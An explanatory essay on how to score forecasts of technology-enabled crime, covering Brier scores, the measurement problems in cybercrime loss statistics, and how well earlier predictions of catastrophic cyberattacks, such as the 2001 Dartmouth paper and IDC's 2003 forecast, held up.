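# How well past forecasts of technology-enabled crime held up, and what they teach about forecasting AI misuse

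## What these forecasts are and how one is scored

Forecasts of technology-enabled crime are statements about what offenders will do with a new tool and how much damage they will cause. Officials, academic researchers and computer security firms have made them since the 1990s, first about the internet, then about mobile phones and cryptocurrency, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the older forecasts can now be checked against what happened, and the results help in judging the newer ones about AI. Scoring a forecast takes a few technical terms and a little arithmetic, mostly from weather forecasting.

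*Cyber crime* (McGuire and Dowling, 2013), an evidence review for the UK Home Office, divides cyber crime into two kinds, a division most officials now use. Cyber-dependent crimes are offences that people can commit only with computers or networks, such as hacking, spreading viruses, or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences, such as fraud and theft, whose scale or reach computers increase. *Cybercrime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, uses nearly the same wording.

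*Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (Lusthaus, 2024) argues that the distinction is less clear in practice. A gang that spreads malicious software must still trick people into installing it, then collect and launder the money, so many of these schemes are bank fraud or extortion. This helps forecasters: if ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) is a form of extortion, they can consult extortion's long history instead of treating ransomware as a new crime with no past rate to start from.

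### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a statement about the future that will prove right or wrong by a stated date, such as "A British bank will lose more than £100 million to a single computer intrusion before 2030." A scenario describes a possible future without giving its probability. For example, no event can refute a story about a gang that empties a bank with cloned voices, because the story describes only what could happen.

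The purpose of a warning, by contrast, is to get somebody to act. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, defines a warning as an explicit communication about a potentially adverse change in the threat, meant to persuade decision-makers and prompt an informed decision. A warning is useless if it comes too late and gives its author a reputation for false alarms if it comes too early.

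Even professionals use the word "forecasting" loosely. According to War on the Rocks, the 2019 US National Intelligence Strategy uses it to mean developing potential scenarios. Anyone scoring an old threat report therefore has to check whether each sentence is a prediction.

The sorting matters because a warning can be sound even when the event is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs £1 for every £20 of damage it would prevent. A 10% chance of the damage then justifies the precaution, even though nothing will happen nine times out of ten. Meteorologists openly accept this. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body that studies how to check weather forecasts, says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified where a miss is costly, and gives fog at airports as an example. A false alarm therefore counts heavily against somebody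 who gave a 90% chance, but doesn't prove bad judgement in somebody who warned of a 10% risk.

### Resolution criteria

Scoring a forecast requires first deciding whether it came true. Resolution criteria are the rules, set in advance, for making that decision. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless taxi company. "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart.

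Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a public forecasting website, tell question writers to define every term, name an authoritative source, think through borderline cases, and say what happens if the source stops publishing. They also include a test, which they credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because states now fight without declaring war. The remedy is to replace one large question with several smaller ones that each pass.

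A precisely worded question can still resolve in a way that doesn't match what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it, so the question resolved "no". The same problem can affect any crime question that relies on a police record or a security firm's tally, because a crime can happen without being recorded in either.

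### Calibration, the Brier score and skill

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will occur.

Calibration is useful but not sufficient. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

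The Brier score separates them. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on it, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09. In the rain example, the useful forecaster scores 0 and the other scores 0.25.

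*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes a standard way to split the score into three parts: a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, plus a term that depends only on how common the event is. Both rain forecasters have a calibration penalty of zero and a third term of 0.25. The useful forecaster also gets a credit of 0.25 for telling wet days from dry, which cancels the third term.

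Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p, so forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious score worse on average. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring system that would not tempt US Weather Bureau staff to game it instead of saying what they believed.

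A raw score means little until it has something to stand against. Brier's own example covers ten forecasts on occasions when it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, while somebody who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so today's scores are half as large: 0.095 and 0.21.) The skill score puts the comparison in one number:

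Skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ simple rival's Brier score)

Brier's forecaster scores 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the rival forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The rival forecast is usually "no change" or the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. The base rate should be the one people knew on the day of the forecast. Brier pointed out that nobody knows in advance that it will rain three times in ten, and that a rival forecast of 20%, based on old records, would have done slightly worse, at 0.44 on the original scale.

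The skill score reveals base-rate neglect, which means judging from a vivid story while ignoring how common the event is. Two surveys that McGuire and Dowling cite each found that around 3% of internet users had lost money in the previous year through fraudulent messages or fake websites. A reader who has just finished one victim's harrowing account might put the yearly risk for an ordinary user at 30%. Over many users, that reader's expected Brier score is about 0.102, which looks nearly as good as the 0.095 of Brier's rain forecaster. But saying 3% for everyone would score 0.029, so the reader's skill is about −2.5, much worse than using the base rate. Raw Brier scores tend to look good for rare events even when the forecasts are poor, and most serious crimes are rare for any one person in any one year.

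Small samples also make it hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question, but the gap on individual questions has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error, the usual rough bar for ruling out luck, only after more than 300 independent questions. A firm that publishes ten predictions a year would need more than three decades to make that many.

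### Why crime is harder to score than rain

A crime forecast, unlike a rain forecast, can change what it predicts. If people act on a warning and prevent the crime, the forecast may look wrong.

A case from October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning prevented harm or overstated the threat. PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers found bugs in it in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Then a team at Calif, working with AI, built attacks that exploited them. News of the flaws, which were named PHP2Shell, set off mass patching around the world, as Kerner (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell explained*. By 30 October, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked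 whether the security industry had overreacted.

A quiet month could mean that the patching worked, that the danger was smaller than it looked, or that the worst was still to come. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) supports the second explanation, reporting that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Each explanation leads to a different verdict on the people who raised the alarm.

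When people act on a warning and the predicted harm does not occur, the best evidence of whether their action prevented it comes from those who did not act. If exposed servers that nobody patched also stay unharmed for months, patching is not why the others were spared. A forecaster can also address this problem by making the forecast conditional. A forecast that begins "if fewer than half of affected servers have the fix by 1 November, then..." is scored only if the condition holds. Metaculus asks its question writers to avoid questions where a forecast could make itself wrong, but professional crime forecasters can rarely avoid them.

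The same episode shows how vague wording makes a forecast hard to score. Suppose the prediction was "criminals will exploit PHP2Shell on a massive scale". On 22 October, Arghire (2026) reported mass activity in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. That same day, Constantin reported that the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked. Later that month, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The prediction came true within days if attempts count as exploitation but, on these reports, had not come true if only break-ins count. A forecaster who never specified which was meant can claim success either way.

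Memory also distorts the record, because people repeat the predictions that came spectacularly true or now look silly and forget the rest. A fair test uses a list of predictions fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. The list can be every prediction in a given document, or the answers to a survey that put one dated question to many experts, as the Pew Research Center's did on a major internet attack. The test must also count the events that nobody predicted. In a made-up year of weather from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, forecasters predict rain on 120 days and are right on 82 of them. Their hit rate, meaning the share of predictions that came true, is 68%. (Meteorologists call this the success ratio and use "hit rate" for the share of events that were forecast.) The 68% doesn't count the 23 other days when it rained and nobody had predicted it.

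Finally, offenders and defenders react to each other. Lusthaus notes that when robbers began using cars, the police responded with mobile units. Spam fell from 89% of all email in 2010 to 69% in 2012, according to figures from the security firm Symantec quoted by McGuire and Dowling. The fall was partly credited to the closure of botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the spam. A forecaster in 2010 who studied only the spammers would have missed this cause. Defence can also provoke attack, because a published fix shows attackers where the hole was. Arghire dates the mass activity against PHP to shortly after the patches were released. Crime can therefore rise or fall suddenly, so a forecast for next year deserves more confidence than one for the next decade.

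### Making a vague prediction scorable

"Attacks will become more sophisticated" could appear in any year's threat report. Turning it into a forecast takes six steps.

1. Decide what is supposed to become sophisticated. Most cyber criminals have fairly low skills and get their tools from online markets, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. The tools could improve while the average attacker becomes less able, which would make the prediction true of one and false of the other. Choose the tools.

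2. Find something to count. Symantec detected 403 million variants of malicious software in 2011, up from 286 million in 2010, and that rise of 41% might pass for proof. But a variant can be a trivial change to an old program, and McGuire and Dowling caution that security firms seldom explain how they reach their figures. A closer measure is the number of "zero-day" flaws, those that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

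3. Name a source, a threshold and a date. Google's security researchers have published yearly counts of zero-day flaws. The forecast becomes: "Google's first published count for 2027 will exceed its first published count for 2026 by at least 20%, as of 31 December 2028."

4. Deal with the awkward cases now. Later revisions do not count. If Google stops publishing, or changes its definition, the question is void.

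5. Attach a probability, whether it comes from one analyst, a panel or a betting market, and pick the rival. Say the forecaster gives 60%, and that such a jump happened in 35% of past years (both numbers are invented). If the count jumps, the forecaster scores 0.16 against the rival's 0.42, a skill of 0.62. If it does not, the scores are 0.36 and 0.12, and skill falls to about −1.9. Such a swing on a single question is why one result proves so little.

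6. Ask whether the count still stands for the original claim. It could rise because defenders have become better at spotting zero-day attacks, with no change in the attackers at all. A second question helps here, for instance on whether the median time between a fix and the first recorded attack will shorten. If the two answers disagree, "more sophisticated" was covering more than one claim, and each needs its own probability.

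## Establishing how much crime there was

To score a crime forecast, you need a measure of the crime, and two measures of the same crime can move in opposite directions. Suppose an analyst had forecast in December 2024 that remote banking fraud, in which thieves get into a victim's account online or by phone, would get worse in Britain the next year. The forecast would have been right if scored by cases, which rose 11% to 37,646 in 2025, but wrong if scored by losses, which fell 27% to £104.4 million, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026).

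Banks can count these thefts from their own books. No comparable count exists for most online crime, so forecasters use police records, complaint centres, security firms' detection logs, and victim surveys.

### What each source misses

Police records contain only the crimes that victims report and officers write down. Their categories also have to stay stable so that years can be compared, and new offences fit old categories badly. The Police Foundation, a British think tank, says this is partly why fraud and cyber crime were slow to enter official British figures. Crime was moving online rather than shrinking. A forecaster who had predicted a wave of online fraud would have looked wrong until the official count changed.

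Complaint centres depend on victims knowing they exist. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 288,000 complaints in 2015 and more than a million in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Nobody knows how much of that rise is due to more crime and how much to more reporting. The loss figures are also supplied by victims. For 2025, the centre logged just over 3,600 ransomware complaints with losses of $32.3 million. According to Security Point Break (2026), the FBI considers such totals too low because many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs.

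Security firms count the attacks their products detect, so a firm that gains customers or improves its detector will record more attacks even if the true number stays the same. The firms also sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to prefer higher counts. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) found that the numbers of phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords), attackers and types of malicious software were persistently over-reported. This led some police forces to conclude that the problem was too diffuse to tackle, when a few gangs were behind many of the incidents.

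Surveys of victims pick up crimes that nobody reported. Roy Morgan's *Cybercrime in Australia 2024* reports an online survey of 10,335 people, run by the Australian Institute of Criminology, in which 9.5% had been victims of fraud or a scam in the previous year and 21.9% had been victims of identity crime. One false "yes" in a sample that size changes the rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Financial losses are much harder to measure by survey. In the talk *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), one of Anderson's co-authors, cited a six-country European study that put losses at €10 per person per year and an Australian survey that suggested hundreds of dollars. Clayton attributed the difference to inconsistent questions and methods.

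### Why a few answers can make a national total

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, explains why loss surveys go wrong. These surveys scale up the losses reported by a sample to estimate the total for a country. If 5,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent reports adds $40,000 to the estimate. One person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 therefore adds $1 billion, an example from the pair's 2012 *New York Times* article, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012). Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out in an opinion poll, but not in a loss survey, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

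The estimate could still be too low. If a respondent who lost $25,000 doesn't report it, the estimate falls by $1 billion. But only the few respondents with large losses can lower it this way, whereas any of the 5,000 can raise it by inventing a loss or adding a zero to a real one.

The US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft in 2006 and estimated total losses of $15.6 billion, compared with $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008. The commission had excluded two answers from the 2006 estimate, one as "not identity theft" and the other as "inconsistent with the record". Including them would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the 2006 total to about $53 billion and making the series look nearly flat. Whether a forecast that identity theft would fall in 2006 looks correct therefore depends on whether those two answers are counted.

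Even when everyone answers honestly, a survey's estimate of total losses can depend heavily on one respondent. In a survey of 1,000 people about a crime that affects 2% of them, only 20 have losses to report. If those losses are as concentrated as American household wealth, about half the estimate will come from one of the 20. Florêncio and Herley suggest checking for concentration by dividing the mean loss by the median. The ratio is about four for US wealth, and it was nearly ten for one set of IC3 complaints (a mean of $5,580 and a median of $575). They would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration.

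Surveys can also overstate rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half of those who report being victims may be lying. If victims are five times as likely as others to answer the survey, the survey will overstate the crime rate about fivefold.

Experts told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that a flawed method of estimating costs is still useful if an organisation applies it consistently. That is true when the error stays about the same size from year to year. But in the identity theft surveys, two answers could have introduced an error more than twice the published total.

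### Separating the costs

In February 2011 the defence contractor Detica, in a report for the UK Cabinet Office, put the yearly cost of cyber crime to Britain at £27 billion, or about 1.8% of national output. It assigned £21 billion of this to companies, mostly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed it, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked for a sounder answer. Anderson and colleagues responded by taking each type of crime separately, looking for the best evidence on it, and keeping four amounts apart. For phishing they would be:

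- criminal revenue, the money that thieves withdraw from victims' accounts;
- direct losses, which add the victims' other costs, such as the time they spend resetting passwords;
- indirect losses, such as the branch staff a bank keeps on because customers no longer trust its website;
- defence costs, such as spam filters and police work.

The cost to society is the sum of the last three. A forecast that "cybercrime will cost £10 billion" could mean any of these amounts, which differ enormously. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam.

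The team found that tax and welfare fraud, old crimes that now happen online, cost the typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Frauds that the internet had transformed, such as card fraud, cost a few pounds. Crimes that could not exist without computers cost tens of pence, though defending against them could cost ten times as much. The evidence was uneven. For instance, the banks' figure of £135 million for online card fraud in 2010 was a minimum, because it left out fraud that nobody noticed and claims that banks wrongly refused. The team suspected that bank losses had recently fallen partly because banks were pushing the cost onto shops and cardholders.

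*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the 2012 study, with six of the original eight authors and three new ones. Phones had since replaced PCs as the usual consumer device and many services had moved to the cloud, but most of the pattern of cybercrime had stayed the same. About half of all property crime, by number and by value, was now online. The team had guessed this in 2012, and victim surveys in several countries had since confirmed it. Some crimes had shrunk for reasons that had little to do with policing. Clayton's slides show yearly telecoms fraud falling from $40 billion to $29.2 billion, largely because phone calls had become cheaper and so less worth stealing.

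### Choosing a denominator

The 2019 study also found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. To take invented figures, if fraud rises from £100 million to £210 million while payments rise from £100 billion to £230 billion, losses more than double, but the loss on each £1,000 spent falls from £1 to 91p. A forecast that payment fraud would double was therefore correct, even though paying by card did not become more dangerous.

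Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, applied the same correction to cyber crime as a whole. A town of 1,000 people with 100 violent crimes a year is more dangerous than a city of 100,000 with 1,000 such crimes. People usually allow for this when reading crime statistics, but security firms mostly reported raw counts or yearly percentage changes. Jardine divided counts of attacks, software flaws and costs from 2008 to 2014 by measures of the internet's size, such as users, websites and the volume of data. In more than 30 comparisons, the adjusted trend always looked better than the raw one. For some measures, including newly discovered flaws, the raw count rose while the adjusted figure fell.

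Some of these adjustments are more convincing than others. Dividing the number of fraud victims by the number of users gives a user's risk of becoming a victim. The number of software flaws per user is harder to interpret, because a flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who runs it, however many there are. Data traffic is also a doubtful divisor, because a household that starts streaming films uses far more data but gains few new ways of being robbed. Jardine wrote in *Mind the denominator* (2018) that "normalisation cannot make bad measures good", and warned that the underlying data gave only a partial view.

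How crime is measured should depend on the question. A forecast of a shopper's risk should use fraud per pound spent, while a police chief planning next year's staffing needs the number of cases. Sometimes the right denominator is disputed; analysts disagree, for example, about which cryptocurrency transactions to count.

Even a well-chosen rate can mislead when the mix of people behind it changes. Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, points to Simpson's paradox, in which every group improves while the total gets worse. Suppose 900 people use laptops, of whom 2% get infected each year, and 100 use phones, of whom 10% do. The overall rate is 2.8%. Later the rates fall to 1% and 8%, but half the people now use phones, and the overall rate rises to 4.5%. Both devices have become safer, and a forecaster who said so would look wrong on the headline figure. (The numbers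 are invented.)

### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large cases make up most of the total. Yearly totals then vary widely even if crimes are no more frequent and tend to be no worse than before. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested this in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), using a public list of American data breaches since 2005 that gave the number of exposed records for 2,253 of them. The sizes of these breaches were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, while the 2015 breach of the health insurer Anthem exposed 80 million, about 25,000 times as many.

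The researchers then fitted models in which the size and frequency of breaches could rise or fall over time. The models that fitted best had no trend in either. Yet Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from a single breach first estimated at 200 million records, and when the estimate was later cut to 3.1 million, the overall rise fell to 282%. When the researchers simulated thousands of years from their trendless model, a rise that large appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year changes. So even without a trend, someone who predicts every year that exposed records will nearly quadruple can expect to be right about one year in six.

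Edwards and colleagues also made testable forecasts. For the three years to 15 September 2018, they gave a 25.7% chance of at least one malicious breach in the United States of 80 million records or more, and a 16.2% chance of one of 130 million or more. Both events happened. Yahoo disclosed two breaches in 2016, each affecting at least 500 million accounts, and the credit bureau Equifax disclosed one in 2017 that affected more than 140 million people. Three such breaches are much stronger evidence against the 16.2% forecast than one would be, because if breaches arrive independently at the rate the forecast implies, the chance of three or more is below one in a thousand. Either very large breaches had become more common or the log-normal curve had underestimated their frequency from the start. The researchers had noticed that breaches above a million records already strayed from the curve.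 A model can fit ten years of ordinary breaches well and still misjudge how often the few very large ones occur, even though those account for most of the exposed records.

Converting breached records into dollar costs widened the uncertainty further. The upper estimate for three years of breaches was $179 billion, which assumed a flat $201 per record. The lower estimate was $3.87 billion, which assumed that larger breaches cost less per record.

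### The trillion-dollar figures

The best-known totals for global cyber crime come from methods that none of this work supports. In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies had lost more than $1 trillion worldwide the year before, and President Obama cited the figure in a speech that May. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) reported for ProPublica that it came from a marketing firm's survey of about 1,000 executives, whose companies put their combined losses of intellectual property at $4.6 billion. McAfee staff from technology, marketing and sales then multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed, which gave a total more than 200 times the executives' combined guesses. The $1 trillion figure was in the press release but not in the report, and the Purdue University researchers who had analysed the survey objected to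 it.

The reporters could find no original source for an even older figure, $250 billion a year in intellectual property stolen from American companies. Symantec had taken it from a paper that cited the FBI. The FBI pointed to a document that attributed the figure to the US Trade Representative, whose office pointed to the Chamber of Commerce, which cited the FBI.

McAfee later cut its estimate to $300 billion, then returned to $1 trillion in 2020 after a survey of 1,500 companies. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures thought this far too low. Morgan (2020), in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*, gave the firm's own figures: $3 trillion in 2015, $6 trillion in 2021 and $10.5 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is the 2021 figure compounded at the firm's forecast growth rate of 15% a year (6 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 10.5). In August 2026 Cybersecurity Ventures (2026) described it as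 "a figure we have been compounding upward". The firm expects growth of only about 2.5% a year from 2026, which gives $12.2 trillion in 2031, the same total it forecast in May 2025.

No one can say whether Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast for 2025 came true, because nobody measured 2025 by the same definition. The total includes stolen money, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and harm to reputation, but Morgan gives no separate amounts for them. Morgan cites as confirmation the many companies, media outlets and institutions that have repeated the numbers, including the World Economic Forum, which credited Cybersecurity Ventures. The firm's figures are also inconsistent. Its press release *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (2025) put the 2020 cost at about $1 trillion, a sixth of the firm's figure for 2021.

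Official estimates are far smaller than the global series implies. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) compared that series with a UK Home Office estimate of £1.1 billion for 2015–16, which covered prevention, property losses and response. Anderson and colleagues put Britain's share of world output at about 5%, and 5% of $3 trillion is $150 billion, roughly 90 times the Home Office figure.

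People in the United States reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI for 2025, in 1,008,597 complaints, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). If America bore a quarter of the supposed $10.5 trillion global loss, about its share of the world economy, its losses would be about 125 times the reported amount. Unreported crime could explain that gap only if victims reported less than 1% of what they lose. Otherwise, most of the difference must come from losses such as those to industrial espionage, for which Clayton found "no compelling evidence as to the level of losses".

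The FBI total is heavy-tailed too. Cryptocurrency was involved in 18% of complaints but 54% of losses. Those complaints averaged about $63,000 each, compared with $11,500 for the rest, so a forecast of total losses is largely a forecast of cryptocurrency fraud.

Victim surveys show that cyber crime is common but mostly not ruinous, and that it has not risen steadily. *Cybercrime in Australia 2024* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2025) reports that the share of victims who had suffered more than one type of cyber crime fell from 43% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, while average losses after recovered money was deducted did not change. In *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026), 28.7% of victims said the crime had disrupted the everyday running of their business, twice the share who said it had hurt the business's reputation or revenue.

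### Who bears the loss

Some of the growth in reported losses is probably real, and *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* (Moore, 2025) offers an explanation that has little to do with technology. Moore, who co-wrote both cost studies, divided the FBI's categories by who usually pays. Banks and other intermediaries generally cover losses from card fraud and phishing, while victims generally bear those from investment scams and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or a boss and asks for a payment.

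| Losses reported to the FBI | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries usually liable | $915m | $628m | −31% |
| Intermediaries usually not liable | $6,666m | $11,489m | +72% |
| of which investment fraud | $1,456m | $4,570m | +214% |
| of which business email compromise | $2,396m | $2,947m | +23% |

Moore's explanation is that banks invest in stopping the frauds they pay for, and criminals move to the ones they don't. In an older precedent, American banks had to refund disputed cash machine withdrawals while British banks could often refuse, and Britain had more fraud per person despite similar technology. The same reasoning applies to business email compromise, which Clayton's 2019 talk predicted would fall in the "medium term", once accountants regained the upper hand. Reported losses instead rose from $1.3 billion in 2018 to $2.9 billion in 2023. Clayton gave no date,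 so the prediction hasn't strictly failed, but it relied on the victims' own accountants to stop a fraud that banks had little financial reason to fight.

The FBI data alone can't show why reported losses are smaller for the kinds of fraud that banks refund. A customer whose bank refunds a stolen payment has less reason to complain to the FBI, or may report no loss, so these losses would look small even if banks were no better at preventing fraud. Investment scams can also take someone's life savings, while card fraud often takes a few hundred dollars, regardless of who is liable.

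A change in British rules offers a better test of Moore's account. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money, up to £85,000 per case. If liability drives prevention, these losses should fall. Payment Expert (2026) reported that they rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses from payments the account holder never authorised fell 5%. That counts against a quick effect, but one year is a short trial. The rules also don't cover payments abroad, and Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that losses on those were already rising sharply. If domestic losses fall over the next few years while foreign ones grow, Moore's account will look much stronger. A forecaster who wants to test it should ask for the two figures separately,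 because their total could rise whether or not domestic losses fall.

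## Scoring the forecasts of a catastrophic internet attack

In 1991 Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, told a committee of the US Congress that the country's badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to occur". Officials have repeated the comparison with Japan's 1941 surprise attack ever since. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) follows the phrase through American debate up to 2016 and finds that it almost always meant a computer attack with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did most to spread the fear, often with little evidence and without saying who would attack, and news media repeated their claims uncritically.

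Most forecasts of a catastrophic internet attack have no date, so they can't be scored. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that terrorists or hostile states wouldn't need to blow up the World Trade Center, because they could shut down America's banking system by computer from Libya, Tehran or Pyongyang. Lawson (2011) points out in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* that terrorists instead attacked the building with hijacked aircraft. But Toffler set no deadline, so his prediction about the banks is still open. Between 2001 and 2014, several forecasters did give a date or a triggering event for such an attack.

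### The Dartmouth analysis of September 2001

Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a security institute at Dartmouth College published *Cyber Attacks During the War on Terrorism* (Vatis, 2001), a forecast of what hackers would do once the United States retaliated. Michael Vatis, the institute's director, saw "a strong possibility of cyber attacks" from four groups. He had founded the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, so the paper was close to official thinking. Ten years later, Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, checked the forecast group by group.

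| Group | Forecast in 2001 | Healey's finding ten years on |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | A "possibility" of attacks on critical infrastructure | No notable attack; they used computers for support, such as stealing card details |
| States that the US might target | "May" use cyber attacks if attacked | No noteworthy retaliation |
| Sympathisers and anti-US hackers | More likely to attack than terrorists or states; might form a broad coalition | Forgettable attacks and no coalition |
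| Thrill seekers | "Extremely high" likelihood of attacks, with little skill | A nuisance, but not notably part of the conflict |

Healey called the predictions "well-reasoned and reasonable". Vatis deserves credit for the ranking, because the groups rated most likely to attack were the ones that caused at least some trouble. The probabilities are harder to score, because a forecast that uses "possibility" or "may" cannot turn out wrong. No terrorist attack came, so reading "possibility" as 10% gives a Brier score of 0.01, while reading it as 60% gives 0.36. Vatis also described the paper as a "clear warning to policymakers", and a warning can be justified even when the chance of an attack is 10%.

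The forecast was based on four conflicts, including Kosovo and the dispute between India and Pakistan. Pro-Pakistan hackers had defaced 45 Indian websites in 1999 and 275 in the first eight months of 2001. But Vatis's team had picked conflicts that led to cyber attacks, so the cases couldn't show how often conflicts lead to them. The harm in these cases was also modest. During the Kosovo war, for example, attackers at times brought NATO's servers to a standstill, apparently without affecting the bombing campaign. Vatis's team conceded that the vast majority of such attacks had been nuisances. They also claimed that a combined attack could disable infrastructure and kill people, but nothing like that had happened in the four cases.

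One technical prediction did much better. The paper cited researchers who expected computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, to spread across the internet in minutes. This capability forecast, about what a technology would be able to do, came true within 16 months, when the Slammer worm reached most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes in January 2003. The accompanying harm forecast, about the damage people would do with such tools, was that a hostile group might use a worm to wreck infrastructure during the war on terrorism. Slammer caused considerable damage, but experts did not attribute it to terrorists or a hostile government, according to The Guardian's *The paranoia that paid off* (2003).

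### IDC's prediction for 2003

In December 2002 the market research firm IDC made a forecast that is much easier to score. ITBusiness.ca quoted IDC's research chief, John Gantz, as saying, "There will be a major cyber-terrorism event in 2003." Frauenheim (2002), in *IDC: Cyberterror to hit in 2003*, reported that IDC expected the event to hurt the economy and cripple the internet for at least a day or two. Gantz expected a war with Iraq to "galvanize hackers".

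The Iraq war began in March 2003 without the predicted attack. The Guardian reported that by late April the US military had seen no significant rise in attempts to break into its computers, and Symantec was counting as many attacks as two months earlier. Hackers had defaced about 20,000 websites, mostly in the first few days, but one specialist thought many of those hackers would have defaced sites even without the war. No terrorist group took down the internet later that year either.

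Yet 2003 was a very bad year for malicious software. In *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, Johansmeyer (2026) compiled public estimates of the losses from large cyber events since 1998, and 2003 was the costliest year. In *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, the insurance data firm Verisk put the damage from the email worm Sobig at $37 billion and from Slammer at $750 million. These figures would have supported a forecast of a record year for worms. IDC instead predicted who would attack and how long the internet would be down, and was wrong about both.

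Gantz said that IDC usually got seven of its ten yearly predictions right. If that meant a 70% chance for each one, the firm scored 0.49 on cyberterrorism, against 0.0025 for a rival who gave it 5% (lower is better). But some of the ten were easier than others, such as the prediction that people would get more spam. A forecaster who makes enough easy predictions can be right 70% of the time and still miss every prediction that would have changed what a customer did. The cyberterrorism prediction could have changed customers' decisions, since Gantz answered "probably, yes" when asked whether it meant security should be the top priority for business.

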